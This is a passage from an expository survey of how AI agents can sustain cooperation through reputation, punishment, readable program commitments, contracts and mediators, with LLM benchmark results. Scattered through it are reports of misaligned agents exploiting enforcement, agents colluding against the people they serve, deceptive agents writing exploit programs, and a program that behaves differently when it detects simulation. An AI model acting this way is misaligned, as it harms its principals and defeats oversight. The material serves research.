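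Agents gradually withheld help from a greedy agent that always defected. When two agents colluded by praising each other and slandering the rest, most models still earned more than the colluders. Replacing the messages with a signal of 0 or 1 sharply reduced cooperation unless the agents shared a convention about which value was good. Reputation can thus depend on the kind of convention that the naming game produces. Here the experimenters supplied that convention, along with the public channel and each agent's fixed identity. The runs were also short, and each agent acted as donor only four times.

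Other results on reputation are mixed. In *SODE* (2026), models cooperated more with opponents that had a high public score, and reasoning models distinguished more sharply between high and low scores. Tewolde and colleagues found that reputation recovered less than a third of the possible gains from cooperation, while repetition recovered more than half. Their agents saw the recent moves of each new partner. Models defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had just defected, so they did punish defection. But they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history, which gives an agent little reason to earn a good record. An agent would need the histories of a partner's earlier partners to tell a justified refusal to cooperate from an unjustified one, but adding these histories slightly reduced cooperation.

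The form of the information may explain part of this difference. Zhu and colleagues gave agents explicit judgments, *SODE* gave them a score, and Tewolde and colleagues gave them raw moves to interpret. The studies also used different games and models, so only Zhu and colleagues' 0-or-1 test is direct evidence that form matters.

### Paying to punish

Refusing to cooperate is a crude sanction in a group because it hurts everyone who shares the benefit. Members may prefer to fine the offender, but then someone has to bear the cost of imposing the fine. Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, using a public goods game for seven agents. Each agent received 20 tokens per round and could put any number into a shared pot. The program multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally, so an agent got back only 0.23 tokens for each one it contributed.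 An agent that kept all 20 tokens therefore ended up with 15.43 more than if it had contributed them all.

Agents could also pay 1 token to take 3 from another agent. If all six contributors do this to a lone free rider, it loses 18 tokens and would have done better to contribute. But the contributions have already been made by then, and a contributor saves a token by leaving the punishment to others. An agent that cooperates but doesn't help to enforce cooperation is a second-order free rider. If just one of the six holds back, the free rider loses only 15 tokens and does better than if it had contributed.

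In the experiment, agents chose each round between a group with sanctions and one without. The four ordinary chat models contributed 13.7 to 18.7 tokens on average, and the reasoning models, from OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini families, contributed 5.4 to 12.6. People in the original experiment had contributed 18.3. Llama 3.3 70B came closest, and almost always chose the group with sanctions, but its agents punished only about 6 times for every 100 rewards, compared with 166 for people. Llama agents had little to punish, since none of them contributed 5 tokens or fewer. But rewards also outnumbered punishments in groups of o1-mini agents, which free-rode 69% of the time. Cooperation in the successful groups probably came more from the models' dispositions than from enforcement.

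These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and their behavior does not show that reasoning makes agents selfish in general. Newer models without explicit reasoning also defected in Tewolde and colleagues' single-round games, while several reasoning models in the gossip experiment cooperated almost completely once it was in their interest. Reasoning models appear to respond more closely to incentives, which makes the quality of enforcement more important.

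Agents seem reluctant to make punishment a duty. In *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026), groups of six agents proposed and voted on their own rules in three games. In 30 runs, no agent proposed a rule requiring costly punishment, although an automated search outside the games found one that worked. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), agents assigned a punishing strategy picked the right targets, including agents that had failed to punish others. But when the experimenters let the model set the size of the penalties, defectors took over by the second iteration, apparently because the penalties were too small.

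Reputation offers a way around the second-order problem. Karthik Panchanathan and Robert Boyd argued in 2004 that an agent that refuses to help another with a bad reputation loses nothing and keeps the resources it would have used to help. Everyone therefore has a reason to carry out the sanction, provided others don't count a justified refusal as an offence. Agents in the gossip experiment punished in this way. Someone still has to report the offence, but sending a message takes far fewer resources than imposing a fine.

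Accusations that take little effort to make are also easy to abuse. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) found that misaligned agents exploited simple enforcement mechanisms to gain an advantage over competitors, without being trained or prompted to do so. Mechanisms they designed to anticipate this resisted exploitation in three simulated environments, at a cost similar to or lower than that of the simpler ones. These results support designed enforcement more than enforcement that agents develop themselves. Sanctions can also uphold harmful rules as effectively as useful ones.

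### Agents that can change their names

Retaliation and reputation both depend on recognising the offender later. Software can change its identity much more easily than people can. An owner can run an agent under a new name, clear its memory, replace the model behind it or start a hundred copies. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists difficulty in forming trust and reputation among the factors that can prevent AI systems from reaching mutually beneficial outcomes.

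Suppose an agent in the server game can take a new name for free after every defection, and its partners treat each new name as a stranger. Tit-for-tat cooperates with strangers, so the agent gets 3 points every round, or 15 over five rounds, while an honest agent earns 10. Charging more than 1 point for a new name would remove the gain, and so would treating newcomers poorly for a period before cooperating with them. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick examined this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). When names are free, a community has to distrust newcomers, which hurts honest newcomers.

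The models that Tewolde and colleagues tested were most cooperative towards partners without a history. That pattern comes from opening rounds, when no agent had a history, so it may only reflect a tendency to cooperate on the first move. But if the models also favoured newcomers in an established market, agents would gain by discarding their records, even good ones.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent's choice between keeping its reputation and exploiting it to steal. A better and longer record brings an agent more business, which makes the record more valuable to keep but also gives the agent more to steal. Suppose an agent earns a 5% fee on the money it handles, could steal half of that money, and would need $2,000 to start again under a new name. If it handles $4,000 a month, it could steal $2,000 instead of earning a $200 fee, but it would be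 $200 worse off after paying for the new name. At $10,000 a month, it could steal $5,000 instead of earning $500, and would be $2,500 ahead after paying for the new name. That gain equals five months of fees, so, leaving aside discounting and running costs, reputation deters this theft only if the agent would need more than five months to win back its customers.

A deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats can remove the incentive to cheat. In this example, a deposit of $2,500 cancels the immediate gain. But honest agents also have to tie up that money, which makes honest business less profitable, as Gatta and colleagues note. Someone also has to hold the deposit and decide when an agent has cheated, so the arrangement needs an institution as well as reputation.

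Copies also make reputation harder to rely on. If two agents run the same model with the same instructions, the record of one is good evidence about the other, so a community could in principle learn about thousands of copies from a few encounters. But outsiders usually can't verify that two agents share a model and instructions, and an owner can change an agent's instructions while keeping its name. Copies can also vouch for one another. The gossip experiment included only two colluding agents, so it didn't test how its agents would cope with an owner who could create hundreds.

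Software does make breaches easier to detect, because a shared log can record every request to a server, whereas people often have to rely on witnesses. With better detection, milder penalties are enough to deter a breach. But the log identifies agents only by name. For example, ERC-8004, a proposed standard for agents on the Ethereum blockchain, gives each agent a persistent identifier to which clients can attach public feedback. According to Gatta and colleagues, this provides an identity within the protocol but not an economic one, because nothing ties the identifier to a person or firm that would bear the consequences of cheating.

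Törnberg proposes holding identifiable human or organisational operators accountable, using records of what their agents did and which models they ran. An operator then could not escape an agent's record by renaming or replacing the agent. Agents could still decide for themselves whom to trust and whom to refuse, but someone outside the interaction would have to verify who operates each one.

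## Commitments that other agents can read

Retaliation works only if agents meet again, and reputation works only if an agent can't discard its record. Two agents that meet only once and can easily change their names can't rely on either. They can still cooperate if each can read the program that will choose the other's move, because each can then make its own cooperation depend on what that program does.

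Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, built on the fact that a program on a shared computer is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read. In a program game, each player submits a program instead of a move. Each program takes the other's source code as input and outputs a move in the underlying game. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could earn more by submitting a different one. The examples below use the server game again, in which two cooperators get 2 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets 0.

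### Cooperating only with exact copies

The simplest such program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If firms A and B both submit it, both cooperate and get 2 points. If A submits anything else, B's program defects and A gets at most 1 point. Neither firm gains by changing its program, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even in a single round.

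Two economists had described programs like this in the 1980s. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls the program CliqueBot, because it cooperates only within a clique of identical programs. It never cooperates with a defector, but two CliqueBots will defect against each other if their code differs by even a comment or a variable name. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to choose them in advance.

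Firms could adopt one published text by convention, as they do with file formats. A firm that fixed a bug in its copy would then lose the other firms' cooperation until they made the same change.

### Proving that the other program cooperates

A less brittle program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how its code is written. Barasz and colleagues studied one called FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. It searches for this proof in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also express statements about programs.

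If the axioms are sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. What happens when two FairBots meet is less obvious, since each seems to need a fact about the other before it can act. Both cooperating and both defecting look consistent. They do in fact cooperate, and the argument runs as follows, where S is the statement "both FairBots cooperate":

1. Suppose a proof of S exists. Each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates, and would therefore cooperate, which makes S true.
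2. This reasoning uses only the text of the two programs, so Peano arithmetic can reproduce it. It can therefore prove the sentence "if S is provable, then S is true".
3. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, a system that can prove this sentence about S can also prove S.
4. A proof of S therefore exists, both FairBots find it, and both cooperate.

The third step is surprising. Löb showed that a proof system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" only for statements S that it can also prove outright, even though people who use the system take this implication for granted for every S. The argument has no counterpart for defection, because FairBot defects only when its search for a proof of cooperation fails, not when it finds a proof of defection.

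FairBot cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages, and with some that use different axioms. But it cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, and so gets 2 points when defecting would earn it 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against an unconditional defector. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against unconditional cooperators.

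Defecting against unconditional cooperators earns PrudentBots more points and also helps to keep out these cooperators, who can undermine tit-for-tat. Among PrudentBots, unconditional cooperators would earn 0 points while PrudentBots earn 2, so selection would remove them. But the protection is incomplete because FairBots do as well as PrudentBots here, and unconditional cooperators could return if FairBots became common by chance.

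A search through all possible proofs might never end. The mathematician Andrew Critch showed that two FairBots still cooperate if each searches only proofs up to a fixed length, provided the limit is high enough. Levine (2026) lists finding the required limit for a specific proof system as an open problem in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians. Levine also reports that Duclaux and colleagues have formalised this kind of cooperation in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, with software that writes the cooperation proofs for pairs of programs.

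### Running the other program

Proofs are of little help if the other program is a large neural network, because it may be impossible to prove anything about its output. An agent's program can instead run the other program to see what it does. But if A's program runs B's and B's runs A's, neither ever finishes.

Oesterheld (2019) solved this in *Robust program equilibrium* with a small element of chance. With probability $\epsilon$, the program cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program and copies its move. When two of these programs meet, each run starts another until one cooperates immediately, and the earlier runs all copy that move. Both programs therefore always cooperate, after an average of $1/\epsilon$ runs each, or ten if $\epsilon = 0.1$.

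To see when this is an equilibrium, suppose A submits the program and B submits one that cooperates with A's with probability $p$. A's program cooperates immediately with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise copies B's, so it cooperates with probability

$$r = \epsilon + (1-\epsilon)p$$

In the server game, an agent that cooperates gives up 1 point whatever the other does, and gains 2 points if the other cooperates. B therefore earns an average of

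$$1 - p + 2r = 1 + 2\epsilon + (1 - 2\epsilon)p$$

If $\epsilon$ is below 1/2, this increases with $p$, so B does best by always cooperating, which earns 2 points. Always defecting earns $1 + 2\epsilon$, or 1.2 points at $\epsilon = 0.1$. At $\epsilon = 1/2$, B earns 2 points whatever it does, and above 1/2, B does best by always defecting. Mutual use of the program is therefore an equilibrium when $\epsilon$ is at most 1/2. The limit depends on the payoffs, and a larger reward for mutual cooperation raises it.

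Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat because both start by cooperating and then copy the other player. The probability of a further simulated round, $1-\epsilon$, must be at least 1/2, the same threshold that the continuation probability had to meet for tit-for-tat to deter constant defection in the repeated server game.

Simulation has two weaknesses that proof doesn't. A defector still receives cooperation with probability $\epsilon$, and lowering $\epsilon$ makes the simulations longer. The simulated program must also be unable to tell that it is in a simulation, or it could cooperate there and defect in the real encounter.

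| Program | Against an exact copy | Against the same rule, written differently | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against an unconditional defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| Simulation with probability $\epsilon$ | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates with probability $\epsilon$ |

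Firms that choose different designs can still cooperate. Oesterheld (2022) proved in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that FairBot and the simulating program cooperate with each other. PrudentBot also cooperates with the simulating program if it is modified slightly to accept programs that usually but not always defect against defectors. CliqueBot defects against all three.

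### Many possible outcomes

Programs are one way to make a commitment conditional on someone else's. In *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010), Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet studied commitment devices in general. They proved that in a two-player game, suitable devices can support any feasible pair of payoffs as an equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least what it could guarantee alone. The result resembles the folk theorem for repeated games but applies to a game played only once. Tennenholtz had proved a similar theorem for programs. According to Fortnow's *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (2008), the version by Kalai and co-authors also covers correlated play, in which both players' moves depend on a shared random event, such as a coin toss that decides whose job runs first.

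The devices need careful design because conditional promises can contradict each other or allow more than one outcome. Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, give the example of two people planning a holiday. If one will go only if the other goes, and the other will go only if the first stays at home, no outcome satisfies both. If each will go only if the other does, they can either both go or both stay at home. Two agents that each promise to cooperate if the other does face the same ambiguity. FairBot resolves it in favour of cooperating by searching for a proof of cooperation, and the simulating program does so by having a chance of cooperating immediately.

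Readable commitments therefore make good outcomes possible but do not guarantee them. Two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium, since neither firm gains by replacing only its own. Unfair outcomes can also be equilibria, including the division that favours A in the repeated game, which here requires only a single encounter. A's program takes more than its half of the server with probability 1/3, B's program always cooperates, and each defects if the other firm submits a different program. B averages 1.33 points and would get at most 1 by changing its program.

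A good outcome for the agents may also be bad for people. If the agents set prices for two competing sellers, cooperation could mean keeping prices high. Levine warns that agents that can read each other could collude against the people they work for, in ways those people cannot match or detect.

### More than two agents

Simulation becomes much harder with a third agent. If each program cooperates immediately with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise runs both of the others, the number of runs can grow without end. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) show in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that when $\epsilon$ is below 1/2, the process finishes with probability only $\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)$, or about 11% at $\epsilon = 0.1$.

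A program could instead pick one of the others at random and copy its move. This works in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting punishes everyone and nobody has to know who defected first. It fails when punishment must target a particular agent. Cooper and colleagues describe a game in which player 1 can punish only by moving points from player 2 to player 3 or from player 3 to player 2. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees a defection, player 2 may only have been responding to an earlier defection by player 3. Punishing player 2 would then reward player 3 for defecting first.

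Their solution gives all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. The programs use it to fix the number of simulated rounds in advance, so each can run all the others and still finish. They also have to store earlier results, since otherwise the average running time can be infinite. These programs can support any feasible outcome that gives every player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it.

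Without shared random numbers, agents cannot achieve some outcomes. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates who divide 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. The others can prevent this only if both hire a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9.

Suppose pirate 1's program defects with probability 3/4. The other two programs each run their own simulations, so each detects the defection at most 3/4 of the time. If their random numbers are independent, both hire a lawyer with a probability of at most 9/16. When pirate 1 defects, it then averages

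$$\tfrac{7}{16}\times 14 + \tfrac{9}{16}\times 9 \approx 11.19$$

When it cooperates, it averages about 9.44, because the others sometimes hire lawyers needlessly. Overall it gets 10.75, more than the 10 it would get from full cooperation. Cooper and colleagues prove that programs that rely only on simulation cannot sustain full cooperation in this game without shared random numbers. Programs that compare texts can sustain it, but they are as brittle as CliqueBot. A public source of random numbers would solve the problem, and an operator could provide one without writing any rules for the agents.

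Choosing among equilibria is also harder in larger groups. Bastianello and Ismail show that with four or more players, every outcome can be an equilibrium if contradictory promises give everyone the worst payoff in the game. The players can arrange their promises so that any single change produces a contradiction, so even players with very low payoffs have no reason to change.

Agents may also need to know something private about one another, such as how urgent a job is. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends simulating programs to this case by making disclosure conditional as well.

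### Chicken and the race to commit

In the server game, a commitment to defect whatever happens gains nothing against a program like FairBot, but in other games an unconditional commitment can gain a lot. Suppose A and B each have an urgent job. Each can yield by running its job slowly, or insist on running it at full speed. If both insist, the server stalls. Game theorists call this kind of game Chicken, after a contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

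| | B yields | B insists |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| A insists | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

An agent does best by insisting when the other yields and yielding when the other insists. If A submits a program that always insists, and B's program reads it and chooses the best reply, B yields, so A gets 3 points and B gets 1. B would have done better if its program had been unable to read A's, or had been just as stubborn. But if both firms submit stubborn programs, both get 0.

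Daniel Kokotajlo called this a commitment race in his 2019 online essay *The Commitment Races Problem*. An agent that commits first can force the other to adapt, so each has a reason to commit as early as possible, perhaps before it understands the situation or knows what the other wants. Waiting to learn more is risky because the agent may learn that its rival has already committed.

Suppose A assigns probability $r$ to B having already committed to insisting, and expects B to yield otherwise. If A commits to insisting, it earns $3(1-r)$ on average. If it yields, it earns $2(1-r) + r = 2 - r$. Committing is better when $r$ is below 1/2. If both agents think they are probably first, both commit and the server stalls.

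Readable commitments also make it easier to gain from a threat without carrying it out. Suppose firm A can flood firm B's service with requests, which would lose A 1 point and B 2 points. Normally, A's agent would gain nothing by doing this after B had refused a demand, so B could ignore the threat. But if A submits a program that floods the service unless B hands over 1 point, B loses 1 point by complying and 2 by refusing. If B complies, A gets the point without having to flood the service. B could protect itself with a program that never complies, but only if A reads it before making the threat binding. Otherwise A's program floods the service and both firms lose points.

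### Conditional commitments and safer conflicts

One reply is that agents can commit conditionally instead of unconditionally. In Chicken, B could submit a program that yields if A's program yields, and otherwise insists. A can then get at most 1 point by departing from mutual yielding, so both can settle on yielding and get 2 points each.

Retaliation doesn't have to be certain to deter A. If B insists with probability $p$ against a program that always insists, A earns $3(1-p)$, which is below 2 once $p$ exceeds 1/3. So B only needs to insist slightly more than a third of the time to leave A with no reason to be stubborn. If A had committed to always insisting anyway, the server would stall in about a third of encounters instead of all of them. B would still lose by retaliating, averaging about 0.67 points instead of the 1 point it would get by always yielding.

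Conditional commitments work less well when the agents disagree about what is fair. If A's program requires at least 60% of the server and B's requires at least 50%, each treats the other as the aggressor and retaliates, even though neither firm set out to exploit the other.

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a way to make such conflicts less harmful without settling who is right. As Levine explains it, the principals (here, the firms) would by default tell their agents to play the original game as well as they can. Oesterheld and Conitzer ask whether the principals can instead change the agents' options and incentives so that no principal does worse, without having to predict how the agents will play. They call such a change a safe Pareto improvement.

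Chicken shows why the agents' incentives matter as well as their options. If the agents can't commit in advance, the game has an equilibrium in which each insists half the time. The server then stalls in a quarter of encounters, and each firm averages 1.5 points. Suppose the firms make a stall less damaging, so that each gets 0.5 points from it instead of 0. If the agents know this, insisting becomes less risky. In the new equilibrium, each insists two-thirds of the time, and both firms are worse off, averaging only 1.33 points.

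Suppose the firms instead tell their agents to treat the milder stall as if it were still worth 0. The agents face the same choice as before, so they should play the same way, whatever that is. Neither firm can do worse, and both do better whenever a stall occurs. If each agent insists half the time, each firm averages 1.625 points.

But the firms have to be able to trust each other's instructions. If A secretly told its agent the true value of a stall, that agent would always insist, and A would average 1.75 points against B's unchanged agent. The approach also leaves the original conflict in place, including any advantage an agent gains by committing first.

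### Whether a language model can be read

All of this assumes that an agent can learn something reliable from another's program. The program of an agent built on a language model consists mostly of the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, give two reasons why another network can't simply take these weights as input. First, a network large enough to process another's weights would itself be larger and harder for the other to process. Second, weights are an ambiguous description of behaviour, because networks that behave alike can have very different weights. Rearranging a network's internal units, for example, changes the list of weights but not what the network does.

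Simulation avoids this problem because A could run B's agent without understanding it. Cooper and colleagues suggest that language models could play program games in which the programs are prompts written by people. To simulate B's agent, though, A would need its model, prompt and stored memory, which B may want to keep private. Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so A might also need many runs to estimate how B's agent will behave.

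Third, the model could write a short program and let it play. Other agents still couldn't read the model's weights, but the weights would no longer matter once the program controlled the move. Lin and colleagues favour this approach, as do Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*. It works only if the other agent understands the code and the code alone determines the move.

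Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested how well language models understand code, using 239 strategies that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model read the strategies and predicted whether each one would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was the most accurate, at 88% with comments and class names removed. It still reached 84% when almost all the names in the code were meaningless strings, so it was not just recognising familiar labels. Mistral Small was right 40% of the time when it answered immediately and 80% when it reasoned in writing first. Models made more mistakes on strategies that used randomness.

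Whether 88% is enough depends on the payoffs. Suppose A's agent cooperates only with programs that it judges to be cooperative, and judges both kinds of program correctly with probability $a$. In the server game, B earns $2a$ by submitting a program that cooperates and $1 + 2(1-a)$ by submitting one that defects, so cooperating is better only if $a$ is above 3/4. The best models in the test exceed this, but they would probably do worse against a rival. The test used strategies from a public library, whereas a firm that wanted to cheat would look for a program that A's agent misreads.

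### Experiments with programs that models write

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents write programs to play against each other. All the agents used the Kimi K2 model, with different instructions. Some were told only to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and some to use deception where it helped. Each pair played ten stages. In each stage, both agents wrote a program, and the two programs played a ten-round game. Before writing the next program, each agent could inspect the opponent's previous one.

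The games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid and hurt each other by taking coins of the other's colour. The deceptive agents wrote the most programs designed to exploit a weakness, and only they often used feints, but they did not substantially outscore their opponents. The cooperative agents mostly wrote programs that defended against the opponent's previous program, and they lost a few points to the other two kinds.

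It is less clear that the agents cooperated because of readable commitments. Their programs examined the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler and were mostly versions of tit-for-tat, which doesn't require reading code. Every game had ten rounds, so the agents could sustain cooperation through ordinary reciprocity. A single-round game would have been a better test of program equilibrium.

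Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to simulate how the three kinds of agent would spread under replicator dynamics. In the Coin Game, agents that only maximised their score took over from every starting mix. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and of deceptive agents were both stable, and the starting mix determined which kind took over. These results cover only one model in two-player games, but they agree with the theory that readable programs allow several equilibria, including bad ones.

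Lin and colleagues used o4-mini to write programs that adapt to each other. The two agents took turns revising their programs, each after reading the other's code and seeing error messages and scores. In three simple coordination games, they quickly reached the best joint outcome. In one of these, the Climbing Game, each agent gains 11 points if both choose the first of three actions, but each loses 30 if one chooses the first and the other the second. In a more complex task, where the agents had to collect food together on a grid, some runs came close to the best known score, but the average was unstable and fell in the later steps.

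In all of these games, the two agents shared a goal, so neither could gain by misleading the other. The results show that models can use each other's code to coordinate, but not that they can make commitments to a rival. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite a 2020 study by Hutter in which reinforcement learning agents did not converge on cooperation, even though they could see each other's strategies.

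In the experiments with written programs, the researchers' software ran each program exactly as the agent had submitted it. Firms that don't trust each other would need a host to run the programs this way, and would also have to prevent agents from acting outside them. An agent that submitted a cooperative program for the shared server, but could still send jobs through another account, would not have committed itself to anything.

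## Contracts that agents negotiate and an outside system enforces

If firms trust the same host, their agents can agree on terms before they act and let the host apply them, without needing to read each other's code. They might sign a side-payment contract, under which each agent still chooses its own moves but owes the others a payment if it makes certain ones. Or they might use a mediator, a program that moves for any agent that delegates to it, following a published plan that depends on how many agents have delegated.

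### How a payment or a mediator changes the server game

Suppose A and B sign a contract under which an agent that defects pays the other 2 points. The payoffs of the server game become:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| A defects | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

A now gets 2 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever B does, and the same holds for B. If both defect, their payments cancel out. The payment goes to the other agent, not to a third party, so it also compensates an agent that cooperates when the other defects.

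A mediator could instead cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and defect on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. This adds a third option for each agent:

| | B cooperates | B defects | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| A delegates | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B delegates, A does best by delegating too. If B doesn't, delegating earns A exactly what defecting would. Both agents delegating is therefore an equilibrium. Both defecting is still an equilibrium too, since an agent that switches to delegating alone still gets 1 point. Delegating is safe only because the mediator defects for a lone delegator. If it cooperated instead, B could defect and get 3 points while A got 0, and delegating would be no safer than cooperating unconditionally.

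Agents can write all of these terms themselves, including the size of a payment, the moves that trigger it and the mediator's plan. But an outside system has to enforce them, either by observing each agent's move and transferring the points or by playing the mediator's moves exactly as published. As with any sanction in the server game, the payment must exceed 1 point to deter defection, and must be larger still if the system sometimes fails to collect it.

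### Agents that propose and vote on terms

Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts and mediators with repetition and reputation in their benchmark, CoopEval. The six players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The prompts told each agent to maximise its own points and gave the moves neutral labels. Every combination of players met three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions.

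The agents played four dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as the server game. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two agents each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers differ, the agent with the lower number gets that number plus 2 and the other gets the lower number minus 2, so each has an incentive to undercut the other. In the public goods game, three agents each keep a point or put it into a pot, which the program multiplies by 1.5 and divides equally. In the trust game, one agent decides whether to hand over more money while the other decides whether to share the proceeds.

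Under contracts and mediation, each agent proposed its own terms. The agents then voted, approving any number of proposals, and the program selected the one with the most approvals, breaking ties at random. A contract took effect only if every agent signed it. With a mediator, each agent decided for itself whether to delegate to it.

The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 is the payoff from full cooperation. The figures for single games were converted to this scale from the reported payoffs.

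| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Traveler's Dilemma | Public goods | Trust game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.32 | n/a |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.23 | n/a |
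| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts have the best average, but their lead over mediation comes almost entirely from the public goods game. GPT-4o and the Qwen model often failed to delegate, even when delegating was the better choice. With three agents, one that doesn't delegate is enough to end cooperation under a mediator like the one above, which probably explains much of the lead. In the trust game, repetition did slightly better than contracts or mediation, even though no one enforced an agreement. The ranking of repetition and mediation is uncertain because the margins of error on their averages overlap.

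The last column shows the result of replicator dynamics, starting from equal shares of the six players. Average payoffs rose almost to the level of full cooperation under repetition, mediation and contracts, but fell to 0.02 without any mechanism. The averages rose because players that handled the mechanisms badly, such as GPT-4o, lost most of their share, not because any model learned. The result therefore applies more to a market in which owners replace agents that earn little than to one in which they keep them.

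In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other agent did, and in the public goods game 94% did. The trust game was harder, with success rates between 50% and 67% for every player except Claude, which reached 83%. Because the agents voted on the proposals, one good proposal was often enough for the whole group.

Contracts can also move points from one agent to another in ways that leave the giver worse off. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point it would have received if everyone had defected. The Qwen model averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 points each agent gets from full cooperation. Claude's score varied widely between runs, but Tewolde and colleagues also observed that Claude was sometimes overly generous under contracts. Across the four games, Gemini without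 reasoning averaged 1.14 on the 0-to-1 scale, more than it would get from full cooperation. Transfers from other agents could explain this, but so could defecting against agents that cooperated.

Contracts can also be too complicated for weaker models. In the Stag Hunt, each agent does best by cooperating if the others cooperate, so cooperation is an equilibrium without any payments. GPT-4o and the Qwen model still failed to cooperate reliably under contracts, although they did so under every other mechanism.

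### Why cooperation is possible but not guaranteed

The theorem that Tewolde and colleagues proved for repetition and reputation also covers contracts and mediation. If some combination of moves would give every player more than a Nash equilibrium such as mutual defection, players with contracts or mediation can reach those better payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no player gains by changing its strategy at any stage, including stages the players never reach, so no strategy relies on an empty threat.

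The proof for contracts gives each agent the following strategy:

1. Propose a contract under which every agent that plays its part in the better outcome collects a large payment from each of the others.
2. Approve and sign only this contract.
3. If it takes effect, play the agreed move. If it doesn't, defect.

In the server game, if each agent pays the other 2 points for cooperating, the payoffs are the same as under the contract above, because the two payments cancel when both cooperate. Cooperating is then the better move, and both agents prefer signing to going without a contract, which would leave them with 1 point each.

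As with repetition and reputation, however, universal defection is still an equilibrium. If B will refuse every contract and then defect, A gains nothing by signing, since a contract needs both signatures. Like the folk theorems for repeated games and for programs, the theorem does not prove that agents will choose the good outcome. The evidence on what agents choose comes from the experiment, in which the models mostly chose well.

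The requirement that everyone sign is important. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2005 result by Jackson and Wilkie that side payments do not achieve cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma when each player commits to its own payments unilaterally. The experimenters, not the agents, chose the signing rule. They also added the vote, because the agents would otherwise have struggled to agree on one of several similar proposals.

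### Promises that fail and contracts that don't

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) introduces CT-Bench, a game in which agents can make promises and break them, whereas agents without a mechanism in CoopEval couldn't make promises. Two agents, Red and Blue, cross a four-by-four board from one corner to the other. To enter a square, an agent must give up a chip of the same colour. Red starts with 14 red chips and 2 green ones, and Blue starts with 14 blue and 2 green. An agent that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and an agent that doesn't scores nothing.

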